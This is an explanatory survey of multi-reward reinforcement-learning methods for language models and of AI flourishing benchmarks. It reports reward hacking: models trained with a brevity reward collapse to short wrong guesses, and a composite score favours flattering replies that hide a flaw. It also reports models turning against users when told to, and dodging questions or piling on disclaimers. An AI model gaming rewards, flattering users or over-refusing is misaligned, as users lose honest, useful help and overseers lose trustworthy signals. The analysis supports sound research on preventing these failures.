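Even with a small weight on brevity, GRPO can strongly favor short wrong answers. At a weight of 0.1, a long right answer earns nine times as much as a short wrong one, but on a hard problem, all eight answers in a group may be wrong. If two of them are short, GRPO gives each of those two an advantage of +1.73 whether the weight is 0.1 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. With the faulty reward for negative answers, a weight of 0.1 was safe on Qwen3-4B, but on a smaller Qwen model, every weight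 the researchers tried, including 0.1, led to nearly 100% negative answers.

Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a small weight should stay small. In Li and colleagues' model, it avoids the shortcut whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below ρ. But in training they tried Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, where it usually collapsed, so a smaller auxiliary weight remains untested. They also trained on the summed reward with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. The model still collapsed at the lower penalty strength they tested and hardly learned at the higher one.

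Taking the lower of the two scores pays nothing for a short wrong answer, so it escapes the theorem, yet it failed almost as badly as the sum. The likely reason is in the table's third row. Correct solutions usually ran past 200 tokens and earned nothing, while a lucky guess earned full marks, so guessing was the quickest way to earn anything. (The next section covers softer versions of the minimum.)

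Li and colleagues' gate, which they call Trust-Anchored Gating, picks one reward as the anchor and pays for the other only when the anchor succeeds:

reward = anchor × (1 + λ × auxiliary) ÷ (1 + λ)

The number λ sets the bonus for earning both rewards, and was 1 in the main experiments. A short wrong answer now earns the same as a long wrong one, so the model learns nothing about length from a group of wrong answers. A long right answer still earns something, which keeps the model working on the problem. In the two-reward setup, the researchers prove that a model trained using GRPO with this gate ends up always making real attempts, as long as those attempts sometimes succeed.

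Even with the gate, a model can sometimes earn more by trading accuracy for brevity. When λ is 1, a short answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6 on average, while a long answer that is always right earns 0.5. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the shortcut and the real attempt have the same chance of earning both rewards. In practice, the brevity bonus lowered the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved by about five percentage points, and lowered it more for the Llama models.

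Li and colleagues choose the anchor by training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the reward that moves it least from its original behaviour. The original model almost never wrote shortcuts such as nine-token guesses, so learning one moves it a long way. In the maths and programming tests, the auxiliary reward moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward did, so the procedure chose correctness every time.

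### When more scores help

Other experiments suggest that scoring several qualities makes reward hacking harder. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that a model can't raise its total much by improving helpfulness if it neglects everything else. They tested reward models on unfamiliar prompts, using a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true goal. Training with an ordinary reward model combined with one that scored several attributes steadily raised the score the larger model gave, while two methods designed to prevent hacking did worse.

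When the researchers used the same combination to pick the best of many replies, it did worse than the ordinary reward model alone, because the attribute model had too little good training data and made the combined score worse. They then trained one reward model to predict both the attribute scores and people's choices. This worked in both tests, and about as well when they used only the overall score and ignored the attributes. The benefit therefore seems to come from what the reward model learns by predicting attributes, not from adding them up during training, so the result doesn't contradict Li and colleagues.

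A second reward can also help directly if it measures what the first one misses. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained image generators on a test of whether the requested objects appeared. The pictures had the right objects but crude compositions and missing backgrounds. Adding a reward based on human preferences brought back richer scenes. A brevity reward doesn't complement a correctness reward in this way, because a guess can be perfectly brief.

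*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) instead attributes multi-reward hacking to weak reward models, which are easier to exploit than strong ones. That may well be true of image generation, and it fits the broken readability scores in translation. It can't explain the brevity experiment, where a program, not a reward model, checked the answer and counted the tokens.

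### From maths to honesty

These experiments used maths, code, translation, images, cited answers and general text quality. None trained a model on honesty or autonomy, so any lesson for flourishing is an inference, and that inference is weaker for some values than for others.

Some parts of a flourishing score are as easy to earn as a reward for brevity. For example, a model can add "it's your decision" to any reply. Finding the flaw in a business plan takes analysis, and a small model may often fail. For that model, honesty is the hard reward, like a correct answer, and a pleasant reply with nothing specific in it is the shortcut. A capable model that has already spotted the flaw can name it in a sentence, but doing so lowers the other three scores. The theorem about hard and easy rewards barely applies to that conflict.

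Graders would also probably score honesty on a range instead of as pass or fail, so eight replies would seldom get identical scores and the training signal would fade more slowly than it does in maths. But the researchers noticed the collapse because maths has an answer key. Nobody has one for whether a decision was really the user's own, so a developer who checked progress with the composite would be like someone reading only the last column of Yuan and colleagues' table.

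Much of the risk depends on whether the values usually rise together. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which were highly correlated, fixed equal weights raised all three. The average went from 57.91 to 78.92, and AMRP added only 0.58. The same reward model supplied the training and test scores, so the test couldn't reveal its faults. Still, honesty and autonomy probably go together on most prompts too, because a clear account of the options serves both. They conflict in conversations like the founder's, but those may be too small a share of the training data to affect the average much. For flourishing, a gradual drift towards whatever is easy to score therefore seems more likely than a collapse as complete as the nine-token guess, and it would be harder to notice.

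### Which value comes first?

The gate worked best in these tests, but it needs one reward to be primary. Li and colleagues say so themselves, and leave cases with several primary rewards, or none, to future work. In maths the choice is obvious. Among the four values in the business plan example it decides the result. With λ at 1 for each of the other values, the gate scores the two replies as follows:

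| Anchor | Reassuring | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| Autonomy | 0.65 | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues choose an anchor by measuring how far each reward moves the model, but they note that a small movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true goal. If the original model already tends to leave decisions to users, training on autonomy may hardly change it. Autonomy would then become the anchor for a reason unrelated to its importance.

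People who think that a good life has several basic values will object to any anchor. Martha Nussbaum, for example, holds that more of one capability cannot make up for the lack of any other. An honesty gate would give no reward to a reply that scored zero on honesty, however much good it did otherwise, but it would still reward an honest reply that scored zero on autonomy.

Pluralists could accept a narrower gate where one value depends on another, such as multiplying the autonomy score by the honesty score. This relies on a claim about what autonomy is, without treating honesty as more important. Brevity depends on correctness in much the same way, since a quick wrong answer saves nobody any time. Relationships depend less on honesty. A reply that hides the flaw but gets the founder to call their family may still do them some good, and giving it no reward would rank honesty above relationships.

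## Do floors, minimums and curved scores help?

An honesty gate suits developers who agree that honesty comes first. Others can combine the scores so that high scores on some values compensate less for a low score on another. They can apply a curve to each score before adding it, use a combined score close to the lowest one, or set a minimum score for a value. If they are willing to rank the values, they can also train under strict priority. Experiments show benefits from all of these methods, but with each one, a change in the settings or grades can reverse which option comes out ahead.

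### Curved rewards

A slice of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and almost nothing to someone who has just eaten. Economists describe this pattern with rules called the Inada conditions. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, apply the idea to rewards. They choose an acceptable level τ for a score and transform the score like this:

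at or below τ: β × (score − τ)

above τ: ln(score − τ + 1)

If β is above 1, falling short of τ lowers the score more than it would in a plain sum. Above τ, each further gain adds less to the score because of the logarithm.

They trained Gemma 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, on one reward for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward, with β at 2 and τ at 0. A larger model then compared its replies with those of a model trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. Excluding ties, the model trained with the transformed reward won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness, but 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties.

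They also tested the two parts of the transformation separately. Each win rate below is against the plain sum and leaves out ties.

| Version | Harmlessness wins | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformation | 75% | 55% | 52% |
| Flattening above τ only | 88% | 82% | 7% |
| Steeper penalty below τ only | 65% | 52% | 60% |

With flattening alone, the model dodged questions, which kept it harmless but made it far less helpful. With only the steeper penalty, which made each point of harmlessness below the threshold count double, the two win rates averaged 62.5%, compared with 63.5% for the full transformation. Flattening the scores above the threshold therefore added little to the benefit of the penalty.

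The comparison was with an equally weighted sum, so a plain sum with a larger weight on harmlessness might have done as well. The equally weighted sum was also a weak baseline. When a user asked what else makes up a culture, the model trained on that sum added a string of disclaimers about not being a doctor.

If a developer applied the same formula to all four values in the business plan example, the choice of threshold would decide which reply wins:

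| τ | Reassuring | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | −0.65 | −0.80 |

When τ is 0.2, the reassuring reply falls only slightly short on honesty, so the penalty is too small to matter. When τ is 0.7, the balanced reply falls short on all four values, and its four small penalties add up to more than the reassuring reply's total penalty.

One threshold may not suit every prompt either. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used a curve that is nearly straight below a reference level and nearly flat well above it. They set the reference separately for each prompt, based on the scores of the starting model's replies or of a stock refusal. Adding the curved scores gave better results than adding the raw ones. But when they used the same reference for every prompt in a helpfulness test,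 the curve did worse than ordinary training.

People's choices reveal only the gaps between scores, so a reward model might give 0 both to a good reply to one question and to a poor reply to another. Maura-Rivero and colleagues used one threshold throughout and still saw a gain, so the problem isn't always serious.

### Soft minimums

In the brevity experiment, rewarding the lower of two scores failed because long correct answers earned nothing. A soft minimum gives the lowest score the most influence but still gives some credit for the others. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, a paper from Apple, start as GDPO does, by normalising each reward within its group of answers. If Z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer beats the group's average on one value, then:

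advantage = −(1/k) × ln(average of e^(−kZ) across the values)

As k approaches 0, this becomes the plain average that GDPO uses. As k grows, it approaches the lowest Z.

Montero and colleagues trained Qwen models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria that a judge model marked as met or not. They raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training, then tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions with detailed marking criteria. The table shows averages over five runs of the 14-billion-parameter model.

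| Training reward | Best checkpoint | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Weighted sum of the criteria | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Lowest normalised score | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| RVPO | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO's main advantage over GDPO is stability, since the GDPO model had lost about 80% of its best score by the end of training. RVPO's lead over a single overall grade is much smaller. At the best checkpoint it is 0.012, less than the typical variation between RVPO's own runs. With seven-billion-parameter models, the overall grade finished slightly ahead, at 0.160 compared with RVPO's 0.152.

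Asking a judge how good a reply is overall therefore gave much of the benefit without a formula. But the judge must still weigh the criteria against each other, and a developer can't see or directly adjust how it does this.

GDPO was also at a disadvantage in this comparison because Montero and colleagues applied the criteria's priority weights, such as 1.0 for essential and 0.3 for optional, before normalising, which cancels them out. When they applied the weights afterwards, GDPO's seven-billion-parameter model finished at 0.213 instead of 0.026, slightly ahead of RVPO's 0.204. These were single runs, and results vary a lot between runs, but they suggest that weights applied after normalising might work as well as a soft minimum.

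The results are also sensitive to the choice of k. Starting k at 1 instead of 0.5 lowered the final score from 0.204 to 0.000, again in single runs. Montero and colleagues chose k using HealthBench results and did not hold out separate data for this choice.

Normalising could cause a further problem for flourishing, because it makes "low" mean lower than the model's other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes eight answers to the would-be founder, each either reassuring or balanced. After normalising, the rules favour these answers:

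| Reassuring answers out of eight | Plain average | Soft minimum (k = 2) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reassuring | Balanced | Balanced |
| 4 | Reassuring | Reassuring | Tie |
| 6 | Reassuring | Reassuring | Reassuring |

The lowest raw score would always favour the balanced answer, by 0.6 to 0.1. But normalising makes the gap between the two answers equally large on all four values. If a model's answers are mostly reassuring, a balanced one looks unusually bad on three values, so training with this kind of soft minimum makes balanced answers even rarer and the model more flattering. If the model is already candid, the soft minimum might keep it that way.

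### Floors

A floor is a minimum level for one value, and gains in other values can't make up for falling below it. One way to build a floor into the reward is to give credit for an easy value only when a harder one reaches a set level. *GDPO* tests this on a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which received one reward for correct maths answers and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens.

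Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often answers ran over the limit. When the model earned the length reward only for correct answers, its accuracy on a hard set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of answers over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. This correctness floor therefore changed the trade-off between accuracy and length, while halving the weight did not.

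Maths answers are either right or wrong, but when a value is graded on a scale, a floor makes the overall score jump at the threshold. Suppose the other three values count only if honesty reaches 0.5. A reply that scores 0.9 on those three and 0.49 on honesty averages 0.12, while the same reply with 0.51 on honesty averages 0.80. An error of 0.02 in the honesty grade could therefore decide the result.

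Constrained training avoids the cliff by applying the limit to the model's average behaviour. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the quantity to maximise as:

helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

During training, the multiplier λ rises when average harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it. A developer therefore chooses an acceptable level of harm, and training finds the weight that achieves it.

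Suppose a developer trains a model on the founder's prompt to maximise the average of the other three values while keeping average honesty at 0.5 or above. If the model can write only the two replies in the example, its best policy is to send the reassuring one 20% of the time. This lowers average honesty to exactly 0.5, which meets the floor, but one founder in five isn't told about the flaw. In theory, λ settles where honesty has 1.8 times the weight of each other value, because the two replies then score the same.

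Later methods tighten the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet its constraint, and proposes a version that meets it with high confidence. If the constraint is on an average, the fifth founder is still unprotected. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. This could help the fifth founder, because it can restrict rare bad replies that an average hides.

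*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets a separate minimum for each secondary objective. This is close to Martha Nussbaum's view that people need a threshold level of every capability. But floors that are each reasonable can be impossible to meet together. If honesty must average at least 0.5 and autonomy at least 0.7, the model can send the reassuring reply at most 20% of the time to meet the first floor, but must send it at least 33% of the time to meet the second. No mixture of the two replies meets both floors, so the model would have to learn a better reply.

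Ceilings can also help. In 2023 Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed training a model only until its reward reaches the point where higher scores stop meaning better quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a version of this method as a comparison. It finds that point by training models to maximise the reward without restraint and plotting their scores against a more trusted measure.

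In the business plan example, capping the scores for autonomy, attention and relationships at 0.7 would lower the reassuring reply's average from 0.70 to 0.55, below the balanced reply's 0.60. It would also remove any reason to add more praise once a score reached the cap. But Wang and colleagues note that finding the right cap requires access to the true measure of quality, which nobody has for flourishing.

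### Strict priority

Strict priority goes further than a floor, but many systems soften it by giving a value priority only up to a threshold. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, compared such a system with a curved score in four small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to deliver bottles without dropping them on the way. The curved score added up the agent's performance and safety scores after transforming each one:

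above zero: ln(score + 1)

at or below zero: 1 − e^(−score)

Losses grow exponentially under this rule, so a large loss on either score outweighs most gains on the other. Smith and colleagues call the rule a soft maximin because it mostly works to improve the lowest score.

In the world with breakable bottles, both agents eventually did equally well, but the strict-priority agent made more mistakes while learning. Smith and colleagues think it sometimes fell into what they call decision paralysis: holding two bottles, it couldn't put one down and avoided moving because it might drop one. An assistant that gives honesty strict priority might similarly avoid discussing the business plan, since any advice could turn out to be misleading.

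One proposal is for an agent to ask a human for help when the curved score rules out the plan with the highest plain sum and no other plan is usable. For an assistant, this could mean asking the founder a question before giving an opinion.

The curved score failed in another world, where the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner. The curved agent ended with an average score of 4.4, while the strict-priority agent scored 40. When the researchers multiplied the safety score by ten, which changed its units but not the world or its dangers, the curved agent also reached 40.

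More recent work has brought strict priority to larger systems. *LPPG-RL* (2025) adjusts each training update so that it doesn't work against any higher-ranked objective, but it handles only a fixed order. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, applied a ranking of five objectives to a 30-billion-parameter language model that solves maths problems:

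1. They train four specialist models, each strong on one or two of the objectives.
2. The main model writes a solution, and graders check it against the objectives in order of priority.
3. The specialist for the first objective that the solution fails corrects the main model. If the solution passes every check, no correction follows.
4. The method removes any part of the correction that opposes the specialists for higher-ranked objectives.

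The table shows how much of the best specialist's improvement the combined model kept. The comparison model earned rewards for reasoning quality and brevity only when its answer was correct.

| Objective, in order of priority | Strict priority | Correctness gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 91% | 57% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 56% |
| Checking its work | −7% | 3% |
| Efficient reasoning | −2% | 31% |
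| Brevity | 28% | 25% |

Strict priority protected the top two objectives but left the next two slightly worse than before training. The gain in accuracy was also small. The best specialist had raised accuracy from 71.1% to 75.2%, so keeping 91% of that improvement instead of 57% means about 74.8% accuracy instead of 73.4%. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of that gap could be chance.

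Both methods did far better than GDPO with equal weights, which cut accuracy to 55.9% as answers shrank from about 16,300 tokens to 6,200. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each of the other rewards raised accuracy to 70.0%, slightly below its starting level.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority can leave the specialists for later objectives with too few corrections. For graded scores, the method counts a reply as failing if it scores below its group's average, as about half usually do. If the four values in the business plan example were independent, the top value would receive about half of all corrections, the next a quarter, then an eighth and a sixteenth. Even if the model became very honest, about half its replies would still be less honest than its own average, so honesty would still receive half the corrections. Giving the last objective so few corrections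 may be acceptable when that objective is brevity, but it would be hard to defend if it were a person's relationships.

### When a grader is wrong

The less a rule lets values compensate for each other, the more its results depend on the least accurate grader and on where each scale has its zero. The geometric mean is 0.60 for the balanced reply and 0.52 for the reassuring one. But if a grader mistakenly gives the reassuring reply 0.2 for honesty instead of 0.1, its geometric mean rises to 0.62, above the balanced reply's. The same mistake raises its plain average only from 0.70 to 0.725.

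If the honesty grade has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other grades are exact, the reassuring reply wins by mistake about 22% of the time. Averaging four independent honesty grades would cut this to about 6%.

Taking the lowest score avoids this reversal, since 0.2 is well below 0.6, but it is more sensitive than the average to a grade that is too low. Suppose an excellent reply deserves 0.8 on all four values, but a grader mistakenly gives it 0.5 for attention. Its average is still 0.725, but its lowest score is now below the balanced reply's 0.6, so the better reply loses. Longer lists of values make this worse. If each grade has a random error of 0.1, the lowest of the balanced reply's four grades will average about 0.50, although the reply deserves 0.6 on every value. With seventeen values, the lowest grade would average about 0.42.

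A consistently lenient grader can also reverse the ranking under a geometric mean. If the honesty grader adds 0.2 to every reply's score, a plain sum still ranks the replies in the same order, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the reassuring reply now has the higher geometric mean, 0.68 to 0.64. Changing the scale can have the same effect, even if the graders make no errors. If they mark all four values from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 1, the reassuring reply scores 4.6, 4.6, 4.6 and 1.4, and the balanced reply scores 3.4 on all four. The reassuring reply's geometric mean is then 3.42, and the balanced reply's is 3.40.

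Montero and colleagues measured how much influence an unreliable grader gains in training. Using three-billion-parameter models, they flipped each verdict on one weak criterion with a probability of one half, so that the criterion carried no information. Taking the lowest score gave this criterion about 2.1 times its equal share of the weight, while the soft minimum gave it about 1.2 times. A plain average would have left its share unchanged. At this scale, the noise had no detectable effect on the models' HealthBench scores.

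However, the flipped verdicts had nothing to do with what the replies said. A judge that mistakes warmth and confidence for honesty would make its errors on exactly the replies that an honesty score is supposed to catch. Averaging several of its grades would not remove the error. Training would also make such replies more common, because any rule that gives low scores extra influence heavily rewards raising the honesty grade, even if the reply is no more honest.

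## What do current flourishing benchmarks measure?

Most public flourishing benchmarks for AI are used to compare finished models, not to train new ones. The benchmarks below grade what a model writes, usually with another model as the judge. They don't measure how people's lives go afterwards, and the few studies that have measured this found things that a judge reading the conversations would probably miss.

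### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark directed by the technology company Gloo. Six of its seven dimensions are the domains of the Global Flourishing Study, and the seventh is faith and spirituality.

The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three quarters have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests of subjects such as anatomy, philosophy and personal finance. The rest ask for advice, and judge models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, grade the replies:

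1. The judge takes on the role of an expert in one dimension, such as a financial professional, and decides whether the reply is relevant to it.
2. The judge answers yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether the user can act on it. Each answer has a weight, and promoting harmful behaviour has a weight of −100.
3. The weighted total can run from −103 to 32.5. Any negative total becomes 0, and the rest are rescaled so that 32.5 becomes 100.

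Each dimension then gets three scores: the share of factual questions the model answered correctly, the average grade for its advice in that dimension, and the average grade for its relevant replies to other dimensions' questions. For example, an answer about retirement savings that suggests talking to family also gets a grade for relationships. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of these three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores.

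In July 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 72, the highest of 28 models, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. Newer models have since replaced all three. None reached the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. They ran each model only once, so gaps of a point or two may be due to chance.

They chose the geometric mean so that a strong score in one area could not hide a weak one elsewhere. The averages across all 28 models show how far it achieves this:

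| Dimension | Average score | Overall gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 81 | 0.11 |
| Health | 72 | 0.12 |
| Relationships | 67 | 0.13 |
| Happiness | 65 | 0.13 |
| Character | 58 | 0.15 |
| Meaning | 56 | 0.15 |
| Faith | 35 | 0.25 |

The geometric mean of this profile is 60.3 and the plain average is 62.0, so the choice of formula hardly matters here. Both formulas allow trade-offs. Under the geometric mean, a point on Faith counts 2.3 times as much as a point on Finances, so a model can offset a one-point loss on Faith by gaining about 2.3 points on Finances.

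Within each dimension, the benchmark takes a plain average of the grades for advice, so good replies can make up for harmful ones. Suppose a model's advice earns 80 on 19 out of 20 questions and is as harmful as possible on the other. Its average is 76, because the benchmark turns negative totals into zeros. Without that rule, the average would be about 60.

The individual scores also raise doubts about what the benchmark measures. GPT-4o mini got 6% on the factual questions for character, which come from a four-option multiple-choice test where guessing would earn about 25%. A result so far below chance suggests a problem with the question format more than a lack of moral sense. The model's other two character scores were 85 and 82, but the geometric mean of all three was only 34, compared with about 58 for a plain average.

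The judges' grades have the opposite problem, because they barely separate strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, answered 23% of the factual health questions correctly, compared with 78% for o3. Yet the judges gave its health advice 88, close to o3's 92. The advice questions may be easier, but the judges could also be rewarding a supportive tone and practical-sounding steps even when the advice is wrong.

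### What belongs on the list?

Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, chose the original domains by asking whether nearly everyone wants them and whether people value them for their own sake. He treats religious community, like family, work and education, as a pathway to flourishing rather than a part of it. Hilliard and colleagues added faith after research by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, found that people with an active church community tend to flourish more.

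That finding supports VanderWeele's position at least as well as it supports that of Hilliard and colleagues. The Global Flourishing Study also found higher life satisfaction among married and more educated people, but that does not mean a benchmark needs a dimension for marriage. Hilliard and colleagues' better argument is that many religious people see communion with God as central to a good life. Faith is an end in itself for those people, but it does not meet VanderWeele's other condition, that nearly everyone wants it.

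Including Faith affects the score more than the choice of formula does. Without Faith, the average profile's score would rise from 60.3 to 66.0, and o3's from 72 to 78.

Other lists differ on more than religion. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) write in *Optimising for Flourishing* that the psychologist Carol Ryff's account of well-being includes autonomy and personal growth, which are not separate dimensions in the Flourishing AI Benchmark. They propose six dimensions of their own: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. Their spiritual dimension covers meaning, hope and moral orientation, whether or not a person is religious.

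Planetary well-being is harder to fit into a score for one person's life. An assistant that finds someone a cheap flight to see their family may help that person while adding to emissions that harm others. A weighted sum of both effects combines a judgement about what is good for the user with one about what the user owes to everyone else.

### ImpactBench and HumaneBench

ImpactBench is the MIT Media Lab's public benchmark. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, gathers 809 narrow metrics from 26 benchmarks. Each metric describes a behaviour that a judge can observe in a conversation, labelled desirable or undesirable. For example, helping a student reason towards their own solution is labelled desirable.

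The October 2026 results cover 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, with six conversations per metric for each model. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. They did well on privacy, creativity and emotional support, and worst on learning and skill development, where they showed desirable behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3%.

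The judge's verdict matched the majority view of human experts in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time, so the judge's verdicts are informative.

Models' rankings changed with the weights, the benchmark and the age of the simulated user. The gap between the best and worst model was 38.6 percentage points for avoiding undesirable behaviour and 15.9 for showing desirable behaviour. Differences in an equally weighted average of the two rates would therefore mostly reflect how well models avoid undesirable behaviour. A model that leads another by 8 points on desirable behaviour but trails it by 20 on avoiding undesirable behaviour would rank above it only if desirable behaviour had more than 2.5 times the weight.

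The number of metrics per topic can also act as a hidden weight. If every metric counts equally, a topic with 60 metrics has twenty times the influence of a topic with three, even if nobody thinks it matters more. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues let readers trace each total back to its metrics and transcripts, which at least shows what produced a ranking.

HumaneBench is closer to the four values in the business plan example. Its eight principles cover attention, choice, relationships, transparency, human capabilities, dignity and safety, long-term well-being, and equity and inclusion, according to All Global News' *AI Benchmark*.

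*Can AI Be Humane?*, an event page from the benchmark's maker, Building Humane Technology, describes tests of 14 models on 800 realistic scenarios, while later news reports count 15 models. One scenario involves a teenager considering unhealthy weight loss. People first graded some replies by hand to check the AI judges, and then GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the judging.

HumaneBench tested each model on the scenarios in three ways: with its default settings, with an instruction to put humane principles first, and with an instruction to disregard the user's well-being. ForkLog, citing the makers' blog, reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably by default, but ten acted harmfully when told to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 kept behaving well. HumaneBench therefore reveals more about how easily a company that deploys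 a model could turn it against its users than about how models normally treat people.

Two of those four models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also judges. They had the top scores for long-term well-being too, at 0.99 and 0.89, according to ContentGrip's *Do your AI tools protect users?*. They may have earned those scores, but a judge may also prefer replies like its own. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash tied for last in some categories even though a related model was a judge. The Flourishing AI Benchmark has a similar overlap, since one of its judges and its top model both come from OpenAI. Hilliard and colleagues say that research on whether models favour their own family is mixed.

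### What happens to people

A judge has access to only the conversation, not the rest of the person's life. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks about losing weight. Advice on diet and exercise is reasonable for most people but could harm someone with a history of disordered eating, and the user may mention that history only much later, or never.

User ratings do not solve this. According to The Decoder, Anthropic searched about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for interactions that could leave people with less control over their own beliefs and decisions. Users at first rated such interactions positively.

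Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) found that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used it. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched their answers to usage records. Users rated their life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships, and reported how intentional, rather than habitual, their AI use was.

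On Claude.ai, time spent was barely related to any of the four scores. Intentional use correlated with self-knowledge at 0.36, relationships at 0.29, capability at 0.21 and life satisfaction at 0.17. These correlations are modest, and the weakest accounts for about 3% of the variation in life satisfaction.

Capability was the only score that fell over the six months. It fell by 0.09 on a five-point scale overall, and by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24. In that age group, 25% reported that one of their skills had declined because of AI, compared with 7% of those aged 45 or older. *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that these answers came from 535 interviews, and that the skills people mentioned most often were writing code line by line and thinking independently.

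People whose use of Claude increased did not lose more confidence than others, so the drop in confidence may not be connected to ImpactBench's finding that models did worst on learning and skills. Many young people also start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less capable.

The study cannot establish causes in either direction. People whose lives are going well may find it easier to use AI deliberately. Anthropic wrote its own survey questions instead of using validated scales, and 72% of the first group did not answer the second survey. If struggling people were more likely to drop out, the results would look too favourable. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson thought the findings plausible but noted that Anthropic has a commercial interest in them.

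*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about causes. Researchers at Stanford and other universities randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants and detected messages sent from other devices.

The two-week group was 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group and met people in person more often. Two weeks after the break ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, and the two-week group also felt more competent and autonomous. The experiment found no significant effect on emotional state or broader well-being. An average of all the measures could therefore have hidden the change in people's social lives.

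These effects are small, and the evidence for them is limited. A quarter of the one-day group and 14% of the two-week group dropped out before the main experiment's final survey. Participants knew how long they had given up AI, which may have affected their answers. All of them had been willing to stop for $40 a week, and people who rely on AI more heavily might have reacted differently.

Any benchmark that grades replies would struggle to detect the likely cause of the change. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and during the break some asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. A judge would find nothing wrong with a clear, accurate recipe from ChatGPT. Any harm would be the loss of a conversation with a relative, which no transcript would show.

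### Return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues want to measure such effects directly and use them to decide which AI systems to adopt. Their August 2026 proposal combines the six dimensions into a weighted sum, F, with weights that add up to 1. It then compares the change in F with the cost, C:

return on flourishing = change in F ÷ C

A ratio like this can rank a small project above a larger one that does more good. If a $1 million project raises F by 2 points and a $10 million project raises it by 15, the small project has the higher return, at 2 points per million dollars compared with 1.5. But an organisation that can fund only one of them, and has no other use for the money, would do more good with the large one.

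They also propose an objective for AI systems themselves:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement or output, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, so flourishing would dominate. But a β near 1 doesn't ensure this unless α also shrinks. For example, if both weights are 1, profit is measured in millions of dollars and F runs from 0 to 100, a $101 million gain in profit outweighs a fall in F from 100 to 0.

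Ruan and colleagues see the danger of compensation and add five conditions for approving an AI system:

1. Its return on flourishing is positive compared with what would have happened without it.
2. No important dimension falls below an agreed threshold.
3. No group of people suffers an unacceptable loss.
4. The result holds under other reasonable weights and measures.
5. No feasible alternative would do better.

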